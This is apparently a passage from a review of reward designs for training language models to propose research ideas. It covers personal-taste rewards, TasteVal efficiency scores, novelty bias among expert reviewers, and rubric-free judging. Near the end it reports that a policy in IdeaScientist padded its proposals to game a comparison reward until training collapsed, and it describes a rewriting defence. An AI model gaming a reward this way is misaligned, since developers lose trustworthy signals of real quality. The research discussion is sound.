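$$R = s_{\text{taste}} - \sum_{d=1}^{5} p_d - p_{\text{format}} - p_{\text{length}}$$

where $s_{\text{taste}}$ is the predicted rating. The five penalties $p_d$, each between 0 and 1, are for weaknesses in novelty, feasibility, significance, coherence and faithfulness to the literature. The PhD researchers preferred their own policy's idea to GPT-4.1's in 19 of 30 pairs and 17 of 30 pairs. A combined result at least this far from even would arise by chance about 15% of the time, so this is weak evidence that the method works for people.

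Few researchers would rate 2,000 ideas for a personal assistant, but the system in *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) needed only 15 comparisons from each person. The system first scores every proposal on six shared criteria, including novelty, depth and generality. A "teacher" model then uses the outcomes of old proposals, such as results and citations, to revise the scoring rules where they went wrong. The model that applies the rules uses only what was known when the proposal was written.

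The system then learns how much weight each researcher gives each criterion. Suppose one proposal scores 4 for novelty and 2 for generality, and another scores 2 and 4. A researcher who gives novelty twice the weight of generality prefers the first by 10 points to 8, and one with the opposite weights prefers the second. Conditional rules cover preferences that fixed weights cannot express. Fan and colleagues found two researchers who made opposite choices between the same proposals, so no single ranking could satisfy both.

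Seven quantum-computing researchers each tested the method on ten new pairs. Its accuracy, weighted by the researchers' confidence, was 0.693, compared with 0.479 for a language model given the 15 earlier comparisons in its prompt. The shared preferences alone, before any personal adjustment, reached 0.680. That is a difference of roughly one pair in 70, so most of the improvement came from the shared preferences. In a separate trial with 20 researchers from several fields, the personalized ranking won 68% of the direct contests that had a winner. The winning proposal was the one that got more engagement, which ranged from opening it to adopting it.

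Personal taste is a sensible target for an assistant that helps one person choose projects. But it is a flawed reward for originality, because a model that learns what a researcher already likes may stop proposing anything that would change their mind.

### Scoring ideas by their results

Graders don't have to judge taste when an experiment's goal is easy to measure. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave 20 language models eight AI research problems, such as selecting training data. Each model designed experiments for the same coding agent to run, then interpreted the results. A model that reaches a certain score with 20 hours on a graphics processor is twice as efficient as an expert who needs 40.

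On *TasteVal*, Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best human attempts, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. Any approach that works gets full credit, however odd it seems. *TasteVal* is a test, not a training method, but its score could also serve as a reward.

Rewarding high scores would not necessarily encourage invention. Jaffe and Sherburn used a language model with web search to sort 540 of the models' chosen solutions by their relation to published work. Some only tuned a known recipe, others combined known parts, and a few changed the structure of a part. None contained a structural component missing from the literature. Neither did the human solutions, of which 72% combined known parts, 20% tuned a known recipe and 8% modified a part. Skilled recombination was enough to do well, so a reward based on these scores would have done little to push the policy toward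 invention.

The tasks also don't test whether a model can choose a problem worth solving. Each comes with a clear measure of success, which most research lacks. In a smaller test on four tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method from two models, and both models' efficiency fell by about half or more, although the drops were not statistically significant.

Cost is another limit. An Opus 5.5 run cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert, but a group of 16 attempts at one problem would cost about $4,500, and GRPO would need many such groups. Literature reports also often have no experiment to run.

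### Do experts mark down novel ideas?

The other signals depend on people's opinions at some point, so any bias against novelty would pass into the reward. The best-known evidence for such a bias is *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016), in which 142 researchers each scored 15 randomly assigned research proposals at a leading medical school. Proposals with very unusual combinations of subject terms got lower scores. Reviewers were also harsher on proposals close to their own expertise, whereas the scientists surveyed by Bao and colleagues favored ideas like their own. These two findings need not conflict, because a reviewer can work in the same field as a proposal without sharing its hypothesis.

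Later evidence points the other way. *Is novel research worth doing?* (Teplitskiy, Peng and colleagues, 2022) examined more than 27,000 manuscripts submitted to 49 journals and found that those citing unusual combinations of journals were more likely to be accepted.

The two results may be compatible, because a journal reviewer can see whether an unusual idea worked, while a grant reviewer has to guess. If this explains the difference, the bias is mostly a reaction to risk and would affect rewards for untested proposals more than those for finished reports. A report includes the evidence for its unexpected conclusion, and a specialist can check whether the sources support it. Neither study measured this for reports, and both defined novelty as an unusual combination of terms or references, which an unoriginal paper can also have.

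### What is lost without items

A verdict on a whole report is harder to check than a verdict on a specific item. A model can write out reasons for its verdict, but those reasons may not be what decided it, especially if the verdict changes when the reports are presented in a different order.

Developers also lose a way to diagnose problems. Mahmoud and colleagues could tell that their policy had become more complete but less accurate and concise because graders had rated those qualities separately. Neither a 60% win rate nor a rising reward would have shown that trade-off. In a tournament, the average reward is always one half, however good the ideas are, so developers need an outside comparison to see any progress.

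The biggest risk of dropping the list may be that text can score higher without being any better. In *IdeaScientist*, for example, a policy trained on comparisons padded its proposals until training collapsed.

Gu and colleagues tried a simple defense, in which another model rewrites each idea in neutral language to remove promotional wording before the reward model scores it. They compared a policy trained with this rewriting to one trained without it. GPT-5.6 Terra, whose scores had been used to train the reward model, chose the policy trained with rewriting in 45 of 76 comparisons. That difference could be due to chance, and rewriting would not remove an invented finding.

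Several groups have combined overall verdicts with explicit criteria, which usually works better than using either alone. Weng and colleagues got better results by adding an overall rating to their rubrics. Gu and colleagues removed parts of their reward one at a time. The policy trained with the full reward beat one trained without the five quality penalties in 69 of 76 comparisons, but beat one trained without the taste score in only 51. The penalties therefore seem to have mattered more than the taste score they were meant to support.

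Terra also judged these contests, and it may have been especially sensitive to the penalties because its own scores had covered novelty, feasibility and significance. The five criteria are also broad enough to apply to any idea, unlike items that name a fact or a conclusion. They discourage weak proposals without specifying what a strong one should contain, so the taste score determines the choice among the remaining proposals.
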